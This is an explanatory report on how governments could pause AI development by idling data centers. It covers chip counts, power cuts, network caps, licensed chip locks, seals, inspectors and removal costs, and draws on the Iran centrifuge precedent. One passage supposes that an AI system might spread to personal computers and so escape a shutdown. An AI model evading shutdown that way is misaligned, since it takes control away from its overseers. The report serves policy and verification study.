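# Idling the World's AI Data Centers: How It Would Be Done and What It Would Cost

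## What would be switched off, and how much of it is there?

A compute pause is a proposed emergency measure in which governments would switch off most of the world's industrial AI hardware for a year or two, then let its owners switch it back on. ("Compute" means computing power.) Its proponents fear that AI systems may soon become too capable to control. They target the hardware because it is expensive, specialized and hard to hide. A leading AI model needs thousands of special chips, in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town. No government has tried such a pause. Its cost would depend on which machines are switched off, for how long, and who owns them.

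### Chips, racks and campuses

An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic, which is mostly many multiplications done at the same time. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, and Google designs its own, the TPU. Chip models vary widely in speed, so analysts count in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of 2023.

Accelerators sit in racks, steel cabinets a little taller than a person. One of Nvidia's recent racks holds 72 accelerators, wired together so closely that they work almost as a single machine. It draws about 130 kilowatts, enough for a hundred American homes. A cluster is a set of racks connected by a fast network so that they can work on one job together. A campus is a site with one or more buildings of racks that share a grid connection.

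Electricity enters the campus at high voltage through a substation. Transformers step it down, and heavy cables carry it to the racks. Batteries and generators provide backup power. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat. In the newest racks, a liquid carries that heat from metal plates on the chips to heat exchangers, and chillers or cooling towers release it outdoors. An operator can stop the machines at several points, from the substation down to a single chip, and the choice affects the cost. In a cold idle, the computing hardware stays off. In a warm idle, it stays powered and cooled but does no work, or only work that the rules still allow.

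### Two designs for a pause

In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a "soft pause" that would let governments cut the world's usable computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a moment of danger, to "buy more time for humanity to prepare", as Windows Central quoted him. Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, put legal liability for harm first and kept the pause for the case where liability is too weak. As groundwork, he pointed to existing proposals for owners to register their hardware and authorities to verify its location. He also sketched a stronger version, in which new industrial accelerators would stop unless three international bodies all signed an approval every week.

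One signature would cover every device, so nobody could exempt a favored user, such as the armies Buterin had in mind. A government also could not ration the surviving 1 to 10 percent of computing power to hospitals, because it would be whatever the scheme does not reach, such as consumer machines and hardware in countries that stay outside. Buterin conceded that the measure is a stopgap, since a laptop may be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today.

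On 17 December 2025, Buterin responded to US Senator Bernie Sanders's call to halt construction of large AI data centers, saying he would rather build a pause button now and press it only if the risks become more acute (Basu, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call*). In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause new US data centers until national safeguards exist (Daly 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*). A moratorium hurts those who planned to build but leaves running machines alone, while a soft pause idles equipment that people have already paid for.

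A third approach leaves most of that equipment in use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI far smarter than people. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing chips, track new ones and restrict research that advances toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips, but controls built into the hardware could later do some of their work. The draft covers the whole world because Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

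The treaty's limits apply to training, the long computation that creates a model, and are measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Inference, which means running finished models for users, would continue. Any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

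Some arithmetic shows why the hardware limit is so low. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. Sixteen of them then manage

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second,

and need about five years to reach 10^24. A campus with 50,000 current accelerators, each a little over twice as fast as an H100, would get there in about six hours. It could cross the prohibited line between two inspections on the same day, so a large site that stays on needs continuous monitoring. That is the main practical weakness of the Scher design when set beside a plain shutdown, which an inspector can confirm from the electricity meter. Its advantage is that the owner goes on earning.

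### Who could give the order

As of December 2026, no international body keeps a register of accelerators or can order them idled. The European Union collects yearly reports on energy and water use from data centers above 500 kilowatts, but these do not count accelerators. In the United States, the closest thing to a shutdown power is a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) announced on 23 July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle or shut them down, and it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so where a system can cause catastrophic harm. The order would apply only to the AI system, so the building and chips could still be used for other work.

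*AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported in mid-September that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) found that a small group of engineers was still working on the tools that could make a slowdown possible. A government might try to extend older emergency powers to data centers, but it would first need to know where the accelerators are. Any estimate of what a pause would cost therefore has to assume registered data centers, meaning sites whose location, owner and accelerators are on record with an authority that can order them idled.

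The proposals are still under discussion. On 1 December 2026, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, named the Scher agreement as one possible model for an international slowdown deal. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, was replying to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had written a day earlier that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable.

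### The installed base

*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published by the research group Epoch AI in January 2026, gives a cumulative total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, covering chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that this hardware needs over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. These are estimates from company reports and analysts, and they count chips sold or delivered. Some of those chips will have failed, and others may not yet be installed in a building with power.

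The total is certainly higher by now. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, which implies that about 10 million of the 15 million units were added that year. The stock would end 2026 near 25 million units if the same number were added again, or at 45 million if it tripled again. Spending plans suggest a total well above 25 million. In early 2026 Amazon forecast capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, Alphabet (Google's parent) $175 to $185 billion, and Meta $115 to $135 billion. Together they forecast around $500 billion, up from about $300 billion in 2025, though these sums also cover warehouses and ordinary cloud servers.

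A 90 percent cut from the January count would leave 1.5 million H100-equivalents running worldwide, slightly fewer than the roughly 1.7 million that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. A 99 percent cut would leave 150,000. By the same estimate, OpenAI had 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 103,000 at the end of 2023. If the world's stock triples every year, a 90 percent cut would undo about two years of growth and a 99 percent cut about four. The remaining machines could still do more than the same number could back then, because training methods have improved since.

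Ownership is concentrated, which makes the order easier to deliver. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all very large cloud companies known as hyperscalers, together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. To reach Buterin's minimum of 90 percent, the authorities would have to idle everything those five own and about two-thirds of what everybody else has. The rest includes the chips of neoclouds, younger firms that rent out accelerators and usually borrow heavily to buy them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, so an idling order would often go to a company that rents chips to the developer whose research prompted the order.

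### Four ways to idle a site

Once an authority has its register, it can idle a data center in four ways:

- It can disable the accelerators remotely, by sending or withholding a digital signal without moving anything.
- It can have the operator power down the racks and then seal them in place, with inspectors returning to check the seals.
- It can have crews remove the chips to bonded storage, a guarded warehouse where goods stay their owner's property but cannot leave without official release.
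- It can let the site run for permitted uses only, for example existing models that serve hospitals, while inspectors watch for anything else.

Sealing and removal are cold idles, and permitted use is a warm one. Remote disabling can be either, depending on whether the operator also cuts the power. An authority could combine these methods, sealing most halls of a campus and leaving one open.

### A reference campus

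Costs are easier to compare on a single site, so this report uses an assumed reference campus. It is mid-sized by current standards and has the inputs below.

| Input | Assumed value | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Computing load | 100 MW | 143 kW per rack |
| Racks | 700 | about 71 accelerators in each |
| Accelerators | 50,000 | 2 kW each, with their share of other electronics |
| Computing hardware | $2.5 billion | $25 million per MW; $50,000 per accelerator |
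| Buildings, cooling and power | $1.5 billion | $15 million per MW |
| Total capital | $4 billion | $40 million per MW |
| Financing | 60 percent borrowed at 8 percent | $2.4 billion of debt, $1.6 billion of owners' money |

The load covers only computing. Cooling and electrical losses add to it, so the whole site might draw 120 MW on a busy day.

The physical figures are close to those of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, but the cost figures are on the low side. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data center costs $50 to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. That is $50 to $60 million per megawatt, compared with $40 million here. Huang sells the chips and was describing the newest generation, so his number is probably near the top of the range. A rougher check on the hardware cost gives a closer match. Scher and colleagues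 give a price of about $31,000 per H100. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 had 1.7 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 gigawatts, or about 900 per megawatt. Together, these give $28 million per megawatt, compared with the assumed $25 million. That estimate may be too high, because it applies an H100's price to a mixed fleet and newer chips tend to cost less per unit of computing power. For a site built at Huang's prices, the capital costs would be 1.25 to 1.5 times the figures here.

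Measured by power, the January 2026 installed base equals at least 100 reference campuses, or $400 billion of capital at the assumed prices. A 90 percent cut spread evenly would idle the equivalent of 90 campuses, or $360 billion of capital. These figures use prices for new equipment, but about a third of the world's accelerators, by computing power, were already more than a year old when Epoch AI counted them.

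## How would the machines be turned off, and what could stay on?

An order to idle the reference campus could take effect in four ways. The operator could cut power to the whole site, disconnect selected racks, or cut or limit the network links. If the chips require a signed authorization to run, an authority could also withhold it, and the machines would stop by themselves.

| Method | Time to take effect | Time to reverse | Ordinary computing in the same building | How an inspector confirms it | Works with today's equipment? |
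|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut site power | Seconds at the breaker, hours if orderly | Minutes at the breaker, longer for the machines | Stops too | Electricity meter, heat images | Yes |
| Unplug racks | About a day for 700 racks | About a day | Keeps running | Rack power meters, a walk through the halls | Yes |
| Cut or narrow network links | Minutes for the outside link, days for links between racks | Similar | May lose its outside connection | Cable checks, traffic recorders | Cutting yes; verifiable narrowing may need up to two years' work |
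| Withhold a signed authorization | Up to a week, if authorizations are weekly | Minutes after a new signature | Keeps running | Random inspection, signed reports from the chips | Not yet |

### Power and plugs

In an orderly shutdown, operators first stop accepting new jobs, let running ones save their progress, and move customers' files and services to other sites. Then they shut down the servers and open the breakers that feed the computing halls. They also have to isolate the backup batteries and generators. In an emergency they could open the breakers at once, but they would lose any work done since the last save. A planned shutdown would go in stages, partly because the sudden loss of a 120 MW customer can disturb the grid.

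Complete shutdown is the method researchers trust most. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats it as the fallback that stays reliable when other checks leave doubt, because an operator can cut power to every chip in a facility from a single point. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes shutting down an AI system that runs only in data centers as fairly straightforward, but says it is unclear whether any shutdown would work if the system had spread to personal computers.

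Finding the sites is harder than switching them off. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but had located only 15 percent in specific buildings. Epoch AI searched public sources for large sites, so governments with inspectors and sales records should do better.

A site-wide power cut also stops ordinary servers, which often share a building with accelerators and may hold a company's payroll or a hospital's records. The Scher agreement calls for governments to avoid housing the two together because it complicates inspection, though Scher and colleagues concede that separating existing equipment may not be worth the effort. Cooling pumps, fire alarms and security cameras would need a separate power supply.

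Disconnecting racks one at a time avoids most of this. A technician opens the rack's breaker, locks it open and pulls the power connectors. If a two-person crew needs 15 minutes per rack, the 700 racks of the reference campus take 175 crew-hours, and ten crews finish in about 18 hours. Operators can also switch servers off remotely within minutes, but they can switch them back on just as quickly. Remote switching is therefore useful for the first hour of a pause, but over the following year inspectors would want locked breakers and probably seals.

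### Network links

A data center's outside link connects it to users, and its internal network connects the accelerators to one another. Cutting the outside link ends service to users within minutes, but a training run could continue if its data were already in the building. Ordinary servers would also lose their users unless they had a separate line.

Cutting a data center's internal network breaks up large training runs, in which thousands of chips exchange results every few seconds. Each rack can still work alone, so network cuts wouldn't stop all computing, but they are a promising way to stop training while users keep access to finished models.

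The outside link is also a good place to monitor a site that stays on. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would record all traffic between a cluster and the outside world for inspectors to check later. The device is only a schematic design so far, and someone would still have to decide which work to permit.

### Chips that need a fresh signature

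An on-chip lock works somewhat like a prepaid meter. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes digital licenses that each unlock a set amount of computation. When the chip has used up that amount, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until the operator supplies another license. The authority signs each license with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot produce signatures.

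Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a simple version for existing chips. Each license is a small file that contains the identity of one chip, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The chip checks the signature, counts down the cycles and halts at zero. Petrie's example license allows 10^15 cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, which is typical of current accelerators, that lasts

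10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 590,000 seconds, or about a week.

Buterin also chose a week, but his scheme uses a single signature that covers every device. In his essay *d/acc* (2025), he says that at least one of the three signing bodies should have no military ties, and that random inspections could verify the scheme. He prefers this to a legal shutdown order because an order would be easier to weaken with exemptions. Petrie's licenses allow exemptions, since an authority could renew the licenses for a hospital's chips and let the rest lapse.

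Either kind of lock stops a chip by default, so the authority does not need to send it an "off" signal. The ordinary servers next to it keep running. Restarting the chip takes only a new signature. But losing the secret keys would disable the chips permanently, so *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) recommends keeping several encrypted backups of the keys in different places.

That later paper proposes building the lock into the hardware of future chips. Thousands of small circuits spread across the chip would each control an essential operation and allow it only with a current license. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5 percent of a chip like the H100. Licenses could last for days, which leaves time to repair a broken connection before a lawful user's machines stop. Chip designers would have to cooperate, however,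 and a flaw in the circuits could block legitimate work.

Published estimates of the time needed depend on the type of lock and on how determined an opponent it must withstand:

- **An update to firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip:** Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version, and deployment within a year, including on chips already sold. Public documentation suggests that the H100 has the necessary security features.
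- **A lock in new hardware:** the same 2024 paper gives two to four years before it could ship with new chips.
- **A secure processor added next to existing chips:** Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that one such design could go through development and testing in under two years, with retrofitting to follow.
- **Controls that hold up against a capable state acting in secret:** Scher and colleagues use an estimate of two to five years for development. They add one to two years for retrofitting, provided that the authorities already track the chips.

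This work has barely started. A firmware project begun in April 2024 could have reached working chips by spring 2025. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues still gave hardware-based controls their lowest readiness rating, which is for ideas without a functional prototype, and gave data-center-level controls their highest. As of November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared in July 2026, seven included on-site inspectors, four kill switches and three firmware licenses.

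If work on a hardware lock began now, Petrie's estimate is that the first locked chips would arrive between late 2028 and late 2030. If the world's stock of computing power kept tripling every year, locked chips would make up two-thirds of it after one year and 90 percent after a little over two. Buterin's minimum cut would become possible through the locks alone between early 2031 and early 2033, or later if growth slowed. Firmware locks could make that cut possible sooner, but they would be less secure. A pause in the next year or two would have to rely on breakers, plugs and inspectors.

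### Running for permitted uses

Article VII of the Scher agreement requires continuous verification of any cluster above the 16-chip limit. If the coalition's technical body decides that its methods cannot rule out prohibited work, the owner must switch the hardware off, and inspectors or approved devices must keep confirming that it is off.

The methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and on-chip controls that could disable the chips remotely. Operators would declare what they run, and the coalition could rerun some of those jobs to see whether the results match. It could also limit the speed of the chips or the links between them. Military sites might get more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. Scher and colleagues admit this could make the agreement look unfair.

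Slower links are useful because training involves far more communication than running a finished model. In the usual form of training, groups of chips work on different examples and then share corrections to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. A group that runs a finished model mostly receives and sends text. Scher and Thiergart calculated the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, on groups of 128 H100s:

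- Training: 405 billion corrections at 2 bytes each come to about 810 gigabytes. The group must send that much every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second.
- Running: the group reads up to 40,000 tokens (word fragments) per second. At about 2 bytes each, that is 85 kilobytes per second.

So training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart then allowed for training methods that communicate much less, which lowered the requirement to about 13 megabytes per second. They suggested an illustrative cap of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second, which is enough for text but would slow such training about a hundredfold. At that speed a group would need 75 days to load the model, so the link would have to open fully at intervals, perhaps every 48 hours. The cap might also be too low for images and video. They judged the approach feasible in less than two years and noted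 that workers could plug and unplug cables at first.

On the reference campus, each rack could form its own group, since its 71 or so accelerators have roughly the computing power of 150 H100s. Workers would leave the wiring inside the racks alone and replace the fast links between them. But a rack is powerful enough to matter even in isolation. At 40 percent of peak speed it performs

150 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6 × 10^16 operations per second,

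and reaches the treaty's prohibited 10^24 in a little over six months. In a pause of one or two years, slow links would therefore need to go together with checks on what each rack is doing.

Running a finished model can also be a problem, because AI agents now do a growing share of the research at leading developers. A bandwidth cap does not stop these agents, since research code is text and needs little bandwidth. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. That judgment is now out of date, but they also warned that such use would be much harder to detect than training.

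*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three technical approaches to checking what running chips do: security features inside the chips, taps on the network cables, and sensors that measure things like power use. Some taps and sensors could be added to existing hardware, but all three approaches need substantial research before states could rely on them. Whistleblower programs, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work are available now, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to cheat.

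Inspection would take many people but little money. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, according to Scher and colleagues. A running data center needs someone there at night too, and staffing one post for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people once leave is included. If the United States and China each kept one inspector on site at all times, the reference campus would need ten. At an assumed $200,000 per person, they would cost $2 million a year, about 1 percent of the $192 million the campus owes in interest. A hundred such campuses would need 1,000 inspectors. Recruiting that many specialists and getting both governments to trust them looks harder than paying them. The owner would also need to keep most of the normal operating crew.

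### What 1 to 10 percent could still serve

By the January 2026 count, a 99 percent cut leaves 150,000 H100-equivalents and a 90 percent cut leaves 1.5 million. The Llama figures give a rough idea of what these could do. Scher and Thiergart report that 16 H100s read about 5,000 tokens per second or write about 1,000, so one H100 reads about 310 or writes about 62. Suppose that a doctor's request involves reading 2,000 tokens of patient notes and writing a 500-token answer. It occupies one chip for

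2,000 ÷ 312.5 + 500 ÷ 62.5 = 14.4 seconds.

At that rate, 150,000 chips could handle 900 million requests a day, or 100 requests each for nine million people. Daytime peaks and larger models would lower that total, while newer serving methods would raise it. Even a 99 percent cut could leave enough capacity for hospitals and emergency services, if the authorities controlled which chips stayed on.

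Other users would notice the cut quickly. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates world demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second, growing about tenfold a year. Based on the Llama figures, the chips left after a 90 percent cut could read about 470 million tokens per second or write about 94 million. That would meet between 2 percent of demand and all of it, depending on the demand estimate and the mix of reading and writing. The chips left after a 99 percent cut would meet a quarter of demand at most. Agents that work through long documents and large bodies of code would probably be cut first, because they use far more tokens than a doctor's question.

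The cut would affect users less if much of today's hardware is used for training and research, because the authorities could give users all the remaining capacity. Developers disclose little about this split, so the table covers a range of possible splits. In each case, the service left equals the share of capacity kept divided by the share that served users before the pause.

| Share of capacity that served users before | Service left after a 90 percent cut | Service left after a 99 percent cut |
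|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 40 percent | 4 percent |
| 50 percent | 20 percent | 2 percent |
| 75 percent | 13 percent | 1.3 percent |

A 90 percent cut could leave 70 racks running at each of 100 campuses, or leave ten campuses fully on and the other 90 off. Keeping only ten campuses on would cut the number of inspectors needed to cover the running sites around the clock from 1,000 to 100. But only those ten would have customers, so governments would face pressure to spread the revenue among all the owners or rotate the permits.

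### Cheaper for owners, harder for inspectors

Permitted work is valuable to an owner because the largest bills continue whether or not the machines run. Interest on the reference campus is about 44 cents per accelerator per hour. Electricity, including cooling, adds about 17 cents at an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. An owner who can rent out every accelerator for 61 cents an hour covers both, before staff and upkeep. The owner also keeps customers and avoids whatever harm a long idle period does to the machines. Without paying work, a warm campus costs more than a cold one because the owner still buys power.

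A cold campus is much easier to inspect than a busy one. Its meter should show a small, steady load, so the 143 kilowatts added by switching on one rack should be noticeable. On a busy 100 MW campus, a change of that size is lost in normal variation in demand. Meter readings also don't show whether a job is summarizing patient notes or doing AI research. Inspectors would need information about the jobs themselves, which contain customers' private data and the developer's most valuable secret, the model. Baker and colleagues propose secure equipment that would analyze such data without revealing it to the inspectors, but much of that equipment does not exist yet.

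## Should idle chips be sealed in place or taken away?

After an operator switches off a campus, inspectors need to know that nobody has switched it back on or moved the chips to another building. They can seal the racks in place, or crews can take the hardware to bonded storage. The owner can keep title in both cases. Sealing is cheaper and disturbs the machines less, but a government that decided to cheat could reconnect all 700 racks of the reference campus in about a day, compared with weeks if the hardware had been removed.

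### Seals, cameras and serial numbers

A tamper-evident seal shows that someone has opened a cabinet, though it can't stop them. The simplest kind is a wire looped through a latch, with its ends joined by a small capsule that has a unique marking. An intruder has to cut the wire or break the capsule, and would need to forge a replacement seal to hide the break. An electronic seal typically sends light around a loop of optical fiber and records the time of any break.

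The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, relies heavily on such seals. In 2024 it verified about 25,800 seals and had 1,359 cameras at 231 facilities, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. Its staff spent 14,777 days in the field and carried out 3,155 verification activities. They had 1,388 sites to cover, so each site averaged a little over two verifications that year, and seals and cameras covered the months in between.

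The equipment is reliable. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that its digital cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems are available more than 99.9 percent of the time. Inspectors can now check the newest passive seals on site instead of sending them back to headquarters. The agency has also installed laser curtains at five facilities. These detect anyone entering a storage area, so inspectors don't have to seal every container in it.

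AI campuses have so many racks that they would need something similar to those curtains. Sealing each rack's breaker and cabinet separately would take 1,400 seals at the reference campus. Eighteen such campuses would need about as many seals as the IAEA verifies in a year. Ten million accelerators would fill 200 campuses and require 280,000 seals.

Inspectors could check a random sample on each visit. Suppose that they check 60 of the 700 racks. If someone has opened 5 percent of the racks, the chance of finding at least one is

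1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 percent.

If someone has opened only seven racks, or 1 percent, the chance falls to about 45 percent. In about four weeks, seven racks working together could reach the 10^24 operations prohibited by the Scher agreement, so a monthly sample of this size would be too weak on its own.

The electricity meter would reveal racks running on site, but not racks moved and run elsewhere. To catch removals, inspectors need cameras at the exits and an inventory of serial numbers. Scher and Thiergart judge that inspectors with physical access could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Inspectors can't read a chip's built-in identity while it is switched off, so they would have to rely on labels, which people can copy. They could power up a few randomly chosen racks to check that the labels match the chips. Tamper-resistant enclosures would be better still, but Baker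 and colleagues list them among the equipment that still needs to be designed.

In 2023 the IAEA had 848 safeguards staff and about €190 million to cover 1,367 sites, or roughly €140,000 per site. Many of those sites are small, and a sealed campus would need more frequent visits. But even at ten times that average, monitoring it would cost less than the $2 million a year for round-the-clock inspectors at a running campus.

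### Article V of the Scher agreement

Article V of the Scher agreement contains the most detailed draft rules for custody of AI chips. Governments would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and bring it into a declared facility. By the same deadline, they would submit a register listing the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, along with the network equipment that links them. They would update the register at least every 90 days.

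Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval from the coalition's technical body. Inspectors could watch the move, and the technical body could demand chain-of-custody records, which show who held the chips at each stage. In an emergency, a government could move chips first and report it as soon as practical.

Article V would also count broken and surplus chips as working ones until the technical body certified their destruction. Otherwise, an owner could report a rack as scrapped and secretly sell the chips. Inspectors would supervise the destruction, and nobody could salvage parts without permission. As a result, an owner could not simply send a faulty board back to the factory for repair.

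Scher and colleagues would leave large data centers where they are, in private ownership. Smaller groups of chips might have to move into a larger facility, where their owners could still use them remotely. The declared sites would also have to be few enough for inspectors to cover. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each one from an international airport within 12 hours.

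Scher and colleagues also consider a faster timetable, in which sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents come under control in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. The reference campus has about 105,000, so it would be in the first group. Inspectors could seal it within those ten days, but removing its hardware would take longer.

### What it takes to empty a campus

To remove a liquid-cooled rack, technicians first disconnect its power and network cables. They close the valves between it and the cooling loop and drain its coolant. An inspector records the serial numbers. The crew then crates the rack upright, attaches sensors that record shocks, and rolls it to a truck. At the warehouse, another inspector checks the seals and serial numbers against the shipping record.

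Nvidia's current 72-chip rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes and is roughly 0.6 meters wide, 1.1 meters deep and 2.2 meters high. It holds 18 compute trays, flat metal drawers with four accelerators each. Crews could remove the whole rack or only the trays.

The estimates below assume that:

- a crew of four removes and crates two racks a day, or two people remove and pack a tray in 20 minutes;
- a crated rack weighs 1.7 tonnes and a packed tray 50 kilograms;
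- a truck carries ten racks or 20 tonnes of trays;
- each rack needs 2.5 square meters of warehouse floor, including aisles, and trays need half as much floor in total because workers can stack them on shelves.

| | Reference campus, whole racks | Reference campus, trays only | Ten million accelerators, whole racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items to move | 700 | 12,600 | 140,000 |
| Crew-days (four people) | 350 | about 260 | 70,000 |
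| Packed weight | 1,190 tonnes | 630 tonnes | 238,000 tonnes |
| Truckloads | 70 | 32 | 14,000 |
| Warehouse floor | 1,750 m² | 875 m² | 350,000 m² |

Ten crews could remove all the racks from the reference campus in 35 working days. To move ten million accelerators within Article V's 120 days, about 580 crews would have to work every day and together load nearly 120 trucks a day. Storing them would take as much space as four or five of the largest distribution centers. This is possible, but few technicians know how to handle these racks, and they work for the manufacturers and data center operators.

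Putting the racks back would take longer, because technicians have to reconnect and refill each one and test it for leaks. If that doubles the labor, ten crews working five days a week would need 14 weeks, and interest on the campus over that time would be about $52 million. If the racks return at a steady pace and each starts earning revenue once it is back, about half of that interest would be on hardware not yet reinstalled.

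Moving the hardware is cheap, but damage could cost far more. At $800 per worker per day, labor for both trips costs $3.4 million. Trucks, crates and two years of warehouse rent might add another $3 million. If each trip ruined 1 percent of the hardware, the damage would cost $50 million in total.

### Iran's centrifuges

The closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium by spinning it, from more than 19,000 to 6,104, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says*. It stored the roughly 13,000 surplus machines under IAEA monitoring at Natanz, its main enrichment site, and did not have to destroy them or send them abroad.

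Iran began removing centrifuges after 18 October 2015. In about four weeks, workers moved 4,112 of them from one hall at Natanz to another, or about 147 a day, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants*. None of these had been enriching uranium, so they were probably the easiest to remove. By 16 January 2016, the number of centrifuges at Natanz had fallen from over 16,000 to 5,060, according to the Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21*. That is an average of about 120 a day over 90 days.

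On the same date, the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed that the surplus machines and their pipework were in Hall B at Natanz under continuous monitoring. Iran had another year to move surplus machines from Fordow, its second enrichment site. *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran* (2017) confirmed that Iran had done so by 15 January 2017, a day before the deadline.

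The whole operation involved about as many items as one reference campus has trays, which is 12,600. At Iran's early pace, emptying that campus would take 86 days. Crews at a data center should be faster, because a tray slides out of a rack and a centrifuge is harder to remove. But removing ten million accelerators would mean emptying the equivalent of 200 such campuses.

The arrangement worked as long as Iran cooperated. The United States left the deal in 2018, and the IAEA reports that Iran has carried out none of its nuclear commitments under the deal since February 2021. In June 2025, Israeli and US attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants. The IAEA (2026) stopped all inspections in the country in February 2026. By June 2026, Iran still had not let inspectors return to the bombed sites, according to Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium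 stocks* (2026).

Seals and cameras at Natanz could let other governments see that Iran was taking centrifuges back, but could not prevent it from doing so. They would have the same limit if used on AI hardware in a national warehouse.

### How much warning each method gives

In arms control, a breakout is a rush to break an agreement before others can respond. Reconnecting a sealed reference campus and performing 10^24 operations would take about a day in total, leaving other governments very little time to respond. If the racks were in a warehouse, ten crews would need 14 weeks to reinstall them all, and fifty crews would need nearly three weeks.

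Removal also has security drawbacks. Satellites can watch a sealed campus, which is a large building with a known power line. Scher and colleagues argue that chips gathered at declared sites are easier to monitor and, if necessary, to disable. A government that seized a warehouse of removed chips could send the racks to many small sites that nobody was watching. An emptied campus would still have 100 megawatts of power and cooling ready for new chips, so inspectors would have to keep watching it.

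Storing the chips in a warehouse in another country would make a breakout much harder. But few governments would send $2.5 billion of their companies' hardware to a place where a rival might refuse to return it.

### Damage, theft and liability

Moving a rack strains parts that normally stay still. Nvidia's design has more than 5,000 copper cables behind the trays, and a hard knock could loosen connections that are difficult to test without power. Leftover coolant can also cause harm in storage. Taking only the trays leaves the cables in place, but crews have to open and later reconnect 12,600 sets of liquid and electrical connections.

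Removal also gives thieves more opportunities, because the chips have to travel by road. At the reference campus's prices, a truckload is worth about $36 million and a rack about $3.6 million. A single tray is worth about $200,000, and two people can carry it. Sealing keeps the trays in a building designed to keep intruders out.

Insurance might not cover either method without new terms. Many US commercial property policies exclude losses from seizure by government order, and some cover can lapse after a building has been vacant for 60 days. Special cover for the $2.5 billion of computing hardware would cost $5 million a year, assuming a premium of 0.2 percent of the hardware's value. Finding an insurer might be a larger problem than the premium, since one warehouse fire could destroy all the hardware.

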